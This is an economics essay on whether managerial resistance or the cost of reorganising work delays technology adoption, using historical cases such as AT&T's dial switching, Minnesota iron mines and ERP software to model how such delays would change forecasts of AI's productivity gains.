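Automating only the shared task raises costs at any scale, because the mismatch costs the company more than the machine saves. Automating everything pays off only above about 3.7 million units, so a small company is right to refuse to automate. A large company that starts by piloting the shared task will get a discouraging result, even though the full change would pay off.

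The model assumes these links and does not measure them. AT&T's documents show that it had to make many changes, but not how many years each one added. Before 1917 the automatic switch was also no better than a good operator, and that alone could explain much of the delay.

### Market size

The evidence on market size is stronger. Feigenbaum and Gross found that large cities generally got dial service first. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so a machine that makes each connection cheaper saves far more in a large city than in a small one.

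| First dial service | Cities | Average adult population in 1910 |
|---|---|---|
| 1921–1925 | 62 | 117,000 |
| 1926–1930 | 114 | 44,000 |
| 1931–1935 | 67 | 18,000 |
| 1936–1940 | 60 | 9,000 |
| After April 1940 or never recorded | 2,660 | 4,000 |

By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 7% of cities ranked below 500. The Depression and wartime limits on copper interrupted the spread, but too briefly to explain why it lasted until 1978. In 1940 more than two-fifths of Americans lived in rural areas, where a few operators could handle all the calls. Many of these places were probably sensible to wait until the equipment became cheaper or the town grew, which means much of the delay from 1940 to 1978 does not count as resistance.

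The small independent companies that competed with AT&T were an exception, installing automatic switches before AT&T did, mostly in small towns. Some of these towns had too few calls to pay for a night operator, so automatic switches made night service possible. Towns with one exchange also didn't have to connect many exchanges to each other, a problem AT&T had yet to solve for big cities.

### Common obstacles, and resistance

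Feigenbaum and Gross chose AT&T partly because it had few of the usual reasons for slow adoption. It was enormous, had skilled managers and could raise capital. It knew the technology well, having tested it for years and studied the independents' exchanges. It also made its own equipment, so no outside supplier could take advantage of it once it had committed.

AT&T was also a regulated monopoly for most of the period, and the economics blog Conversable Economist raises the question of whether competition would have made it automate faster. Feigenbaum and Gross answer that regulation rewarded investment in equipment, because the company could use the cost to justify higher rates. They also cite evidence that cement plants facing more competition were less likely to buy efficient kilns, since each had fewer sales over which to recover the cost. State-run telephone services in other countries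 took about as long as AT&T. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia took from 1912 to 1991.

The best evidence for resistance concerns managers. AT&T left each of its regional Bell companies to decide when to automate, and had to persuade local managers who doubted that automatic switches were reliable or would save money. Price reports that the Bell companies did not reply when Strowger offered them his automatic switch. Their managers thought of the telephone as a personal service, in which operators knew customers by name, took messages and made wake-up calls. Automatic switching made customers do some of the work. Managers changed their minds after the First World War, when operators' wages rose steeply.

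Managers may have been protecting something they were proud of, but automating also meant losing a service that customers valued. AT&T's tests in the early 1900s supported the sceptics of automation. The independent telephone companies had no such attachment to operators and advertised the privacy of automatic calls, yet only about 300,000 American subscribers had automatic service in 1910, perhaps a tenth of the independents' customers based on census counts of telephones.

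Operators were in a weak position to delay the change. Up to 40% of them left each year, so AT&T could shrink the workforce largely by not replacing them.

Resistance may have delayed AT&T's conversion by a few years around 1920. A better estimate would require comparing regional companies that had similar cities but different managers. The comparison of cities by size cannot measure this delay, but it does show that managers generally converted the places with the most to gain first, whatever their opinions.

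### Technologies that fit existing work

Some technologies don't require reorganizing work. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that farmers adopted hybrid corn quickly where it suited the local climate, because they could plant and harvest it much as before. Washing machines replaced hand laundering without changing much else. But barcode scanners were of limited use to a shop until suppliers printed codes on packages and the shop had software to track its stock.

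The US Internal Revenue Service also had to reorganize its work in the 1960s, when it replaced manual processing of tax returns with computers. It had to give taxpayers identification numbers and move work from local branches to central offices. A 1964 government report called this a "total systems approach".

The same AI model can fit into existing work or require a company to reorganize it, depending on how it is used. A tool that marks unusual clauses for a lawyer who still reads every contract fits the existing work, and a legal department could start using it within weeks. A system that approves contracts by itself also affects purchasing, finance and the company's insurance. Forecasters should therefore expect AI to spread faster as an assistant than as a replacement for whole processes, even if nobody objects to either.

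### An accounting system and a production system

Computer systems for offices and factories provide better evidence on how to tell reorganization problems from resistance. The classic study, M. Lynne Markus's *Power, Politics, and MIS Implementation* (1983), compares three explanations of why people resist a new management information system (MIS). As summarized in *The Legacy of "Power and Politics" in Disciplinary Discourse* (Hansen, Lyytinen and Markus, 2006), the first blames the people, who may dislike change or think in ways that don't suit computers. The second blames the system, which may be badly designed or hard to use. Markus preferred the third, which attributes resistance to how the system's design interacts with its setting, and in particular to who gains and loses power from it.

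*Power, Politics and MIS Implementation* (Markus, 1980), an earlier working paper, describes the main case in detail. Golden Triangle, a pseudonym for a chemical and energy company, introduced a financial system in 1975. Previously, accountants in each division had kept their own records and sent summaries to headquarters, so they could explain away an odd result before anyone above them saw it. The new system put every transaction in one database that headquarters controlled.

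Headquarters accountants were delighted with the system, but the divisional accountants complained for years. One division kept a second set of books by hand for two years, until somebody took the ledgers away. The complaints about the system's design were justified, because it broke down often, produced reports late and made data entry slow. By March 1978 the company had fixed most of these faults. A year later the divisional accountants accepted the system for financial reporting but still resisted using it to analyse the profits of individual products.

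If the faults had caused the objections, the objections should have faded once the company fixed the faults. The explanation based on people is little better, because accountants at headquarters and in the divisions had similar training, yet one group liked the system and the other did not. The groups did differ in what they stood to gain or lose.

However, Markus did not measure whether the system saved money, so the case does not fully meet the test for internal resistance. Some of the remaining objections were also practical. One divisional accountant said that producing profit reports with the new system would have meant entering every transaction under one of a thousand product codes, while an existing system already produced the reports with no extra work.

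Another company in the working paper comes closer to a controlled comparison, because it introduced the same production-control system at two plants. The Capital City plant depended on parts from the Athens plant, which often delivered late, and the new system would let Capital City see how late the parts were. Capital City adopted it almost overnight in 1976. Athens kept using its old system and entered data into the new one only often enough to satisfy headquarters. Athens claimed that the new system lacked a report it needed, but adding the report in early 1978 did not change its behaviour. Athens was using the whole system by mid-1979, about two and a half years after Capital City.

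Part of that gap came from the plant's ordinary self-interest, since Athens already had a working computerized system and Capital City had been doing the job by hand. Markus also found that production controllers at Athens turned to the new system when business picked up and they could no longer keep track of orders in their heads. The two and a half years are therefore closer to an upper limit on the delay from resistance. The figure comes from one plant, but it is much shorter than AT&T's delay.

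### The cost of enterprise software and computers

In the 1990s many large companies bought enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which runs accounts, stock, orders and payroll from a single database. *Beyond Computation* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000) cites an estimate that a typical installation had a startup cost of $20.5 million. Hardware made up less than 4% of this, and software licences and development another 16%. The remaining 80% paid for items such as consultants, redesigning business processes and training. The estimate left out the time of the company's own managers.

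The research firm Meta Group surveyed 63 companies with ERP systems in the late 1990s. They took an average of 31 months to see any benefit, including about eight months after the system was in place. That is much longer than most purchasing procedures take, although the 31 months include any delay caused by resistance. ERP moved control of information to headquarters, much as Golden Triangle's system did.

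Computers in general show the same pattern of slow returns. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's *Computing Productivity* (2003) covers 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, firms that bought more computers gained about as much as they would have from any other investment. Over five to seven years, the gains were up to five times larger. This fits the idea that firms needed those years to change how they worked. Better-managed firms may also have bought more computers, which would make the gains from computers look too large, though measuring changes within firms reduces this bias.

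### The productivity J-curve

Spending on reorganization can make measured productivity fall before it rises, so a useful technology may look useless at first. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

Suppose an insurer has 100 employees, who process 100 batches of claims a year. For two years, it assigns ten employees to redesign the work around new software.

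| Year | Staff processing claims | Staff redesigning work | Batches processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 115 |

The insurer's output per employee falls by 10% in year 2 and rises by 28% in year 4. Both figures are misleading because in years 2 and 3 the insurer is also developing a better way of working, which the statistics leave out since nobody buys or sells it. Output per employee rises by 15% from start to finish, and part of that gain is a normal return on the 20 years of staff time the insurer invested.

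Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in official figures once they counted the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software. They inferred this investment, which does not appear in firms' accounts, from stock-market values, so the exact number is uncertain.

The J-curve could help explain why about nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect of AI on productivity. But executives at companies that barely use AI would also report no effect, and the J-curve applies only to companies that are spending heavily on changing how they work.

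### How long adoption has taken

Historical lags give forecasters a rough idea of how long reorganization takes. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half. In many factories, a central steam engine drove the machines through shafts and belts. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the flow of work.

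Lags have shortened since then. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention, but the lag was shorter for newer technologies. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt technologies, while falling further behind in how widely they use them.

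A logistic curve fitted to David's figures for electric motors grows at about 0.15 a year, and one fitted to AT&T's dial telephones from 1930 to 1940 grows at about 0.12. AI has been spreading among American firms at about 0.50 a year. The AI rate is based on the share of firms that use AI at all, while the other two are based on how far the new technology had replaced the old one. Korinek and colleagues assume a 10% diffusion share for mid-2026. From there, growth at the AI rate would bring the share to 39% by the start of 2030, close to their substantial scenario, while growth at the electric motor rate would bring it to only 16%.

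The higher figure is more plausible for assistants that fit existing work. The speed of larger changes depends on whether reorganizing takes less work than it used to. Software companies can update their products for every customer at once, whereas AT&T had to rewire each exchange. AI could also do some of the work that ERP customers paid consultants for, such as moving data, connecting systems and writing training material. It would be less help in deciding which department should be responsible for a mistake.

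### What a forecaster would see

The two explanations lead to different predictions about things other than how much organizations use AI.

| Evidence | If reorganization causes the delay | If resistance causes the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on redesign and training | High before use rises | Low |
| Which units adopt first | Those with the largest savings to spread the cost over | Those where nobody loses staff or control |
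| After the supplier fixes a fault that users complained about | Use rises | Users find another objection |
| Later adopters | Faster, because they copy a method that works | No faster, unless their incentives differ |
| A bonus for the staff affected | Little effect unless it covers the cost | Use rises |

AT&T fits the reorganization column on size and learning. It eventually developed a standard procedure for converting an exchange, and experience from earlier conversions helped with later ones. The soccer-ball factories in Sialkot fit the resistance column, since a payment of about a month's wages was enough to get some firms to use the new die.

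Current evidence on whether reorganizing work delays AI adoption is mixed. Large firms use AI more than small ones, which is consistent with a high fixed cost of reorganization, but the fixed costs of buying and checking software would have the same effect. In Denmark, chatbot use is strongly linked to encouragement from employers. Encouragement requires no redesign of work, so this link is evidence against reorganization as the cause of delay, at least for simple assistants, but it is not clear evidence of resistance.

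Comparing start-ups with established companies does little to show whether reorganizing work or internal resistance delays AI deployment. A start-up that uses AI from its first day has no old procedures to replace and no department heads with staff to protect, so if it moves faster than an established rival, either difference could be the reason.

The two causes can also reinforce each other. A tool that fits existing work may need the support of one manager, while a system that changes ten departments needs the cooperation of ten. If each department independently has a 5% chance of blocking the project, the chance that at least one will is about 40%. Reorganization gives a few reluctant managers more opportunities to cause delay. A forecaster who estimates the two delays separately and adds them will miss this effect.

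## Ways around internal resistance

Managers, unions and purchasing departments can delay a profitable technology only while the organization can afford the delay and nobody bypasses them. Competitors, new owners, executives and ordinary employees can all shorten the delay. Their effect depends on whether they change how the work is done or only give people a new tool.

### Competition and the iron mines

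The best measurement of how competition affects work rules comes from iron mining. Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity*, studied the US and Canadian mines around the Great Lakes, which had sold ore to nearby steel mills for nearly a century, protected from foreign competition by the cost of shipping. In 1994, carrying a ton of ore pellets from Brazil cost $6.50 to Europe and $24.35 to Chicago, and a ton delivered in Europe sold for $38.03. A Brazilian mine would therefore choose Chicago over Europe only if the price in Chicago was above about $55.90, nearly 50 percent more than in Europe.

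Steel production in the United States and Europe collapsed after 1979, and the price of ore in Europe fell with it. Brazilian pellets delivered to Chicago would have cost over 20% more than local ones in the late 1970s, but by the early 1980s they cost over 20% less. Every mine in Minnesota closed for a time while its owners considered shutting it for good.

Until then, machine operators could not replace a fuse or tighten a bolt on their own machines. Repair workers were divided into nearly 30 job categories and did only the work in their own. A broken machine stood idle until the right person arrived, while furnaces and trucks kept burning fuel, so the rules wasted equipment and materials as well as labour. Truck drivers changed shifts at a fixed point in the mine, which idled each truck for perhaps 15 to 30 minutes of an eight-hour shift. During the crisis the mines merged repair jobs,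 let operators look after their machines and had drivers change shifts at the truck. At Minntac, the largest mine in Minnesota, repair work fell from more than half of all hours to about 28%. Employment halved, and output returned to its old level.

| Mines | What changed | Labour productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota pellet mines | Brazilian ore threatened to close them | 55% above its 1980 level by 1984, 122% above by 1987 |
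| Reserve, one of those mines | It closed in the crisis and reopened without a union in 1990 | About four times its 1980 level a few years later |
| Robe River, Australia | New owners imposed new work rules in July 1986 | Tripled in five years |
| Australia and Brazil as a whole | They faced little new competition | Little change during the 1980s |

Schmitz attributes most of the gain to work rules, partly by ruling out other causes. Closing the less productive Minnesota mines never accounted for more than 7% of the improvement. The mines adopted no major new technology, and the measured skills of the Canadian workforce barely changed. The US steel industry adopted a lot of new technology in those years, but its labour productivity rose by 63%, compared with 103% in iron ore. Miners changed many practices informally, so Schmitz could not rank the union mines by how much they had changed.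 The effect of the rules is easier to see at Robe River, which faced no crisis and where the new owners changed the rules abruptly.

The Minnesota mines needed about five years to double their productivity, which is fast compared with the decades AT&T took to replace its operators. But the mines already owned the machines and only had to use them differently. A company that must also redesign its work around a new technology will probably take longer.

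Milder competition reduces resistance much less. Soccer-ball makers in Sialkot competed in export markets, yet for more than a year they didn't use a die that would have cut their costs by 0.82%. Schmitz notes that American car makers loosened their work rules mainly where imports had hit them, and that the big railways kept most of theirs even after deregulation. People seem to give up work rules when they believe their organization might not survive.

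Competition will speed up AI deployment more where AI can cut a larger share of a firm's costs. If a manufacturer spends 1% of its revenue on its legal department, cutting that department by a third saves about 0.3% of revenue, less than the die saved in Sialkot. No rival will bankrupt the manufacturer with a saving that small, so the head of its legal department can resist for years. A law firm that sells contract reviews is more exposed, because a rival with AI could undercut its whole business.

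Schmitz does not settle why the mines kept the old rules so long when owners and workers could have shared the money the rules wasted. They may have disagreed over how to divide it or doubted each other's promises. Greenwood and Weiss (2013), in *Mining Surplus*, later modelled how more competition can raise productivity in an industry where companies and unions had been dividing a protected surplus.

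### Keeping competitors out

Competition has no effect if the law keeps competitors out. In 1932 a cartel of Japanese cement makers required its members to leave 55% of their capacity idle. A few companies with more modern machinery left so that they could expand, but in December 1934 the government made them accept the cartel's limits.

Comin and Hobijn (2006), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, use this case to show how producers with an old technology can get political protection against a new one. They also cite nineteenth-century China, where boat owners and officials who profited from canal transport obstructed railway construction. By the end of the century, China had 829 kilometres of track, while Spain, with about a nineteenth of the area, had 13 times as much. The two countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison illustrates the argument but does not prove it.

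Comin and Hobijn's statistical test covers 20 technologies in 23 rich countries over two centuries. Nobody has records of lobbying on that scale, so they look for its effects. They expect lobbying to be easier where courts are weak, where the government is military or undemocratic, and where legislators face few restraints. Lobbying should matter only if the new technology competes closely with an old one, because otherwise no established producer has both a reason and a chance to stop it. In their data, these political conditions slowed technologies with a close competitor significantly more than technologies without one. They estimate that the effect is about half as large as the differences between countries in how far such technologies had spread.

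That is a large effect, and it depends on the assumption that lobbying links politics to slower adoption. When Comin and Hobijn allow each country to differ in how it treats the two groups of technologies, the estimates for democracy and military rule fall by about half and lose significance, though the estimate for legislators' freedom holds up. The published version, Comin and Hobijn (2009), still concludes that lobbies are an important barrier.

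In Comin and Hobijn's model, a new technology spreads despite lobbying if it is sufficiently better than the old one. Regulation that raises the cost of using a new technology by half can keep out one that is 20% better than the old one, but not one that is twice as good. The telegraph cut the time to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes, an advantage that no protection for couriers could have offset. Mobile phones raised productivity by only about a third over fixed lines, which left much more room for obstruction. Even technologies with small advantages usually spread eventually. An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2005), mentions that the scribes' guild of Paris delayed printing there by 20 years in the fifteenth century.

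Some of the professions most exposed to AI have this kind of protection. Most American states allow only lawyers to own law firms, so a software company cannot open one and undercut existing firms. Arizona dropped this rule in 2021.

### New firms built around AI

New firms avoid the old procedures and departments that slow established ones, but they put pressure on those firms only if they work differently, and they may still copy the habits of their industry. Inland Steel, for example, opened a new Minnesota mine in the late 1970s under essentially the same union contract as existing mines, so it brought no pressure for change.

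Some businesses use AI differently from the typical office worker. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) analysed how businesses use Claude through its programming interface, which lets a company's own software send work to the model. In 77% of these uses, the model was given a task to complete with little or no collaboration, compared with about half of conversations on the Claude website. Software that uses the interface can process every contract that arrives without anyone deciding to open a chatbot, so it is the closest thing in current data to deep deployment. But these customers include established companies as well as new ones, and the figure does not measure how much of their work goes through the model.

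Entrants also start small. If AI-built firms had 1% of an industry's business and doubled their share every year, which few new firms manage for long, they would have 16% after four years. Established firms would still do most of the work, although they might have started to change out of fear.

Buying an established firm is quicker, and Robe River shows what new owners can do. The venture-capital firm General Catalyst uses a version of this strategy, in which AI companies buy service businesses and rebuild the work around their own software. According to TechCrunch (2025), one of these companies, Titan, could automate 38% of typical tasks in trials at firms that manage other businesses' computer systems. That would be deep deployment if it lasted beyond the trials, but the figure comes from a company that has to justify its purchases.

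### Executive mandates and fewer managers

Chief executives can also order their organizations to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees that any team asking for more staff must first show why AI could not do the work. A rule like this gives managers who want large departments a reason to use AI, because ignoring it makes hiring harder, but it does little about the staff they already have.

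Mandates get people to try AI quickly, but much of the use can be worthless, as the Chinese medical-device company found when it fined employees for making too few queries. The new owners of Robe River could judge their results more easily, by weighing the ore.

Surveys from 2026 offer weak evidence that few companies have got much further. PFFC's *AI agents jumped from 12% to 66% task success in one year* reports, citing Stanford's AI Index and McKinsey, that 88% of organizations use AI and 6% say it has had a meaningful effect on profit. DesignRush's *42% of Enterprises Say They're AI Ready, but Agents Hit Dead Ends* reports, citing the software company ServiceNow, that 16% of organizations have integrated AI workflows across their business, down from 30% in 2025. Companies are unlikely to have dismantled that many workflows in a year, so the fall probably reflects a change in the sample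 or a stricter definition of "integrated". Either way, 16% is far below the share of companies that use AI.

Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Deloitte's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that 74% of companies plan to deploy them within two years, but only 21% have a mature way of governing them. A company that mandates AI tools before completing its security review may have to reverse the mandate, as happened to the company in Nanterre when a court suspended its tools.

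The obstacle executives face may not be opposition. In a survey of 281 readers by the technology news site The Information, respondents named the pace of change, lack of time and lack of training as hurdles to AI agents, and did not consider employee resistance a significant one. These readers chose to answer and may not know what their staff think, but their answers are consistent with the evidence that managers more often lack guidance than object.

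Some companies have also removed layers of management. In September 2024, Amazon told its divisions to raise the ratio of non-managers to managers by at least 15% within about six months. Fewer layers should mean fewer people who can stop a project. If each layer has an independent 10% chance of blocking a project, cutting the required approvals from five to three raises its chance of getting through from 59% to 73%.

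But the remaining managers have more people to supervise and less time to check what they hear. In the earlier example based on Aghion and Tirole's model, cutting the chief executive's chance of being informed from 10% to 5% would lower the company's share of the possible profit from 32% to 28%, assuming the department head investigates as much as before. Delayering therefore helps reduce resistance in the middle of an organization but may strengthen resistance further down. Amazon and others cut layers for reasons well beyond AI, and nobody seems to have measured whether flatter companies deploy it faster.

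### Unofficial use

Employees can avoid the approval process by using their own accounts. Challapally and colleagues, whose MIT report produced the disputed 95% figure, also found that workers at over 90% of the companies they surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription. Their sample was small, and one worker may have been enough to count a company among the 90%. Even so, companies clearly cannot keep chatbots out of the office just by not buying them.

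Unofficial use is mostly shallow, and few Danish workers used a chatbot daily if their employer did nothing to support it. A paralegal with a private account can paste in a clause and ask what it means, but the tool has no access to the contract archive, the approval steps stay the same, and nobody plans staffing around unofficial use. Employees who hide their use also don't share what they learn with colleagues. DesignRush reports that in Microsoft's 2026 Work Trend Index, organizational factors accounted for 67% of the reported impact of AI and individual effort for 32%. Microsoft sells AI to organizations and the impact is self-reported, so the exact split deserves little weight.

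Unofficial use may also become harder as AI improves. A chatbot needs only a browser, but an agent that files contracts and updates payment records needs a login to the company's systems, which the employer controls. Unofficial use still pushes employers to buy an approved tool, which may be its most important effect.

### The dispute over advanced AI

Most of this evidence comes from technologies, including current chatbots, that people have to learn and fit into their work. Forecasters disagree about whether the evidence will apply to AI that can do a whole job.

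Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument that internal resistance will not slow AI deployment in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to become a "drop-in remote worker" that joins a company as a new employee would, with its own accounts and a place in the staff chat. Companies take years to rebuild their work around a new tool, but they hire remote employees all the time. Many companies might still be struggling to integrate weaker models when the remote worker arrived, so its economic value could come in a sudden jump.

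On this view, AI could also do much of the work of deployment, such as connecting software, moving data and answering a customer's security questions. In the hypothetical 84-week purchase of a contract tool, the company would save 16 weeks if AI halved the time for defining the need, the security review, the legal terms and the integration. The wait for the next budget, the pilot and the tender would take as long as before. A company that hired the AI as it hires temporary staff might avoid those steps too. The argument for fast diffusion depends heavily on whether companies will allow that.

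The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold the opposing view, which they restated in 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They divide the path from an AI capability to its effects into four stages: developing the capability, building a product, users learning to use it, and organizations and laws adapting. Each stage has its own speed limit. Many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so a better system cannot remove them. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, because modernizing it requires many parties to act together. In slides based on the same work, Narayanan expects the transformation to unfold "over decades".

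Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the parts of a workflow that AI can do are rarely the bottleneck, because earlier technology has already sped up the easy parts. A supplier contract might take 30 days from request to signature, with one day for a lawyer to read it and the rest spent waiting for people. A tool that reads the contract instantly would save about 3% of the time.

Supporters of fast diffusion often respond by citing AI's record so far. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that people have taken up AI faster than they did the personal computer, though very unevenly across the world. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures measure access. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Use then rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing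 the model automatically. This episode supports both sides, because people were slow to change their habits but a change to the product meant they didn't have to.

Another common reply is that AI will soon improve itself and overcome the remaining obstacles. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, treats self-improvement as central to the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it less important, because a better AI design does not change a regulation or persuade a hospital board. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) similarly criticize writers who treat advanced AI as something that dissolves human institutions.

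In a survey of AI researchers cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 and labour to be fully automated only by 2116. The review attributes the later date partly to the need for economic deployment. But the survey told respondents to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. The 69-year gap is therefore little evidence of how long diffusion will take, and it probably results largely from how the two questions were worded.

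The comparison with a new employee is good but incomplete. New employees learn how a company works from colleagues and disorganized documents. Appel and colleagues suggest that some firms may need to make costly investments in data and organization to give a model this kind of context. An AI employee would learn faster than a person once it had the information, so for a typical office the delay looks like months or a few years rather than decades.

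Consent is a harder problem, because a system that can replace a whole team threatens its manager more than a tool that helps the team. But the company also has much more to gain. In the earlier example, the bonus needed to win over the head of the legal department was 17% of the company's expected gain. If the AI could replace the whole department instead of a third of it, both the annual savings and the head's loss from the smaller department would triple. The necessary bonus would rise to $142,000 on average, but the company's expected gain would rise to $1.93 million, so the bonus would be only 7% of it. Even if losing the job cost the head $1 million, the company could pay full compensation and keep about half of the gain. It might still fail to offer the money, as the owners in Sialkot did, but the lost gain would be much harder to overlook.

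AI could also weaken resistance by giving executives information that their departments hold. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* notes that Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI, and objects that such a technology is hardly normal. In Aghion and Tirole's model, raising the chief executive's chance of being informed from 10% to 60% would raise the company's share of the possible profit from 32% to about 70%. Departments would still control many of the records the AI relied on, so a reluctant department head could keep some influence.

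For adoption by organizations, a coherent middle position between Narayanan and Kapoor's view and that of *AI 2027* seems possible, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that one exists. AI that works like an employee could make reorganizing much easier while leaving laws, union contracts and budget cycles largely unchanged. AI would then spread quickly in software companies and slowly in hospitals.

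Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* raises the prior question of whether developers can build such AI in a laboratory at all. If an AI system can learn a job only by doing it in real organizations, slow adoption would delay the development of Aschenbrenner's remote worker.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing new model should change anyone's mind about their view, since it concerns what happens after a capability exists. Evidence against their view would be large, regulated organizations handing whole processes to AI within a year or two of the AI becoming reliable enough, without a long redesign first. For example, a bank might do this for loan applications. A rapid rise in chatbot users would not be evidence against their view.

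Aschenbrenner's view would be hard to defend if AI that could do remote jobs reliably, for less than a wage, had been on sale for two or three years and established companies still gave it only a small part of the work. So far, its supporters can say that no such AI exists. PFFC's article reports that agents succeeded at 66% of ordinary computer tasks in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, up from 12% a year earlier, but an agent that fails a third of the time can't replace an employee. Models have improved since then, and this argument weakens with each new one.

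## How much resistance changes a forecast

Forecasters can calculate how a given delay would change a forecast even though they disagree about whether advanced AI will get past reluctant managers, union contracts and slow purchasing departments. The substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues is a convenient starting point because it represents adoption with a single number, the diffusion share. In that scenario, people use AI on 40% of the instances of affected tasks at the start of 2030, and the productivity formula gives a TFP gain of about 3.2%. Resistance would lower the diffusion share, and the gain would fall in proportion.

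### Three illustrations

The diffusion share starts at 10% in mid-2026. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the ratio of work done with AI to work done without it grows at a constant rate. The ratio is 1 to 9 when the share is 10% and 2 to 3 when it is 40%, so it grows sixfold in three and a half years:

r = ln(6) / 3.5 ≈ 0.51 a year

Suppose some organizations make no further progress for two years and then follow the same curve. By the start of 2030 they have had a year and a half of growth instead of three and a half, and their share is 19%. The table applies this delay first to organizations that hold 30% of the affected tasks, and then to all organizations. The last row shows growth a quarter slower everywhere, without the two-year delay, as if reluctance made every step take a third longer.

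| Case | Diffusion share, start of 2030 | TFP gain | GDP gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added resistance | 40% | 3.2% | 8.3% |
| Two-year standstill for 30% of affected tasks | 34% | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| Two-year standstill for all affected tasks | 19% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Growth a quarter slower everywhere | 30% | 2.4% | 6.2% |

The GDP column scales the 8.3% from Korinek and colleagues' simulation in proportion to the diffusion share. Their equations give a nearly proportional result if the other inputs stay fixed.

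These cases are illustrations, and nobody has estimated that resistance is this large. The TFP formula is an approximation, so the comparisons between rows are more reliable than the individual values. The calculation also ignores any shift of customers from slow organizations to faster ones, which would reduce the loss.

It also gives every instance the same saving, but tools that replace staff may save the most and provoke the most opposition. If the delayed tasks had twice the log saving of the others, with the average unchanged, the gain in the second row would be 2.5% instead of 2.7%. However, a company with more to gain can more easily afford to compensate the people who object.

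Even so, the effect of a two-year standstill for 30% of the work is small compared with the uncertainty about adoption. The middle half of the public's answers about the diffusion share in 2030 ranged from 22% to 61%, which corresponds to TFP gains of 1.8% to 4.9%. The interactive model that accompanies Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* has one setting for adoption, which readers can change, and none for the causes of delay.

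### Counting today's resistance twice

The 10% starting share already includes the effect of organizations that hold AI back, because Korinek and colleagues chose it after looking at Census data on what firms actually did. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) lists company policies that delay or restrict use as one reason uptake has been uneven.

The standstills in the table therefore represent new resistance that begins in mid-2026. Resistance that already existed by then has a much smaller effect. Suppose organizations with 30% of the affected tasks were already two years behind the rest in mid-2026. For the average to be 10%, the leaders must have been at about 12% and the laggards at about 5%. If both groups then grow at 0.51 a year, they reach 46% and 23% by the start of 2030, and the average is 39%. Allowing for the existing lag lowers the forecast by one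 percentage point. A forecaster who took the 10% average and then delayed 30% of the work by another two years would lower the forecast by six points.

Old resistance matters more if it is permanent. If the organizations with 30% of the tasks use no AI and never will, the others must already be at 14%, and the average reaches only 35% in 2030.

The 40% figure for 2030 probably includes some allowance for resistance too, because Korinek and colleagues chose it partly with earlier, slower-spreading technologies in mind, and those also had to overcome resistance from managers and unions.

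Forecasters who estimate adoption speed from data face the same problem, and their results depend heavily on the data they use. According to Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organization, the share of American firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, an r of about 0.5, which is close to the scenario's. But The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of work hours assisted by generative AI rose only from 4.1% to 6.3% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, an r of about 0.26. Starting from 10%, the lower r would bring the diffusion share to 22% in 2030 and the TFP gain to 1.7%.

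Hours worked with AI are a closer measure of deployment than the number of firms using it. They also cover all work, including tasks that AI only recently became able to do, so use within a fixed set of tasks probably grew even more slowly. Choosing the hours series instead of the firm series lowers the forecast almost as much as a two-year standstill in every organization. The slower growth already includes the effect of every manager who held AI back in those two years, so a forecaster who uses it should not deduct for them again.

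A forecast fitted to past use needs a separate term for resistance only if resistance will change. The reaction of managers who pulled back after watching a video on job displacement suggests that resistance might grow as AI moves from helping a department to replacing part of it. It might shrink as employers tell their staff what they may use.

There is little sign so far that resistance is increasing. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. By early October, 24.6% were using it. If firms had met much more resistance than they expected, AI use would probably have fallen short of those expectations. But this series measures only whether a firm uses AI, and resistance is more likely to limit how much work the firm gives it.

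### What the evidence can supply

A forecaster who expects new resistance needs three further numbers. If d is the diffusion share without it, the share with it is

d′ = d − q(1 − b)(d − d_L)

where q is the share of affected work in places that resist, b is the chance that someone gets around the resistance, and d_L is the diffusion share where the delay holds. For the start of 2030, d_L is 29% after a one-year standstill, 19% after two years and 13% after three. A standstill that lasts until 2030 leaves it at 10%.

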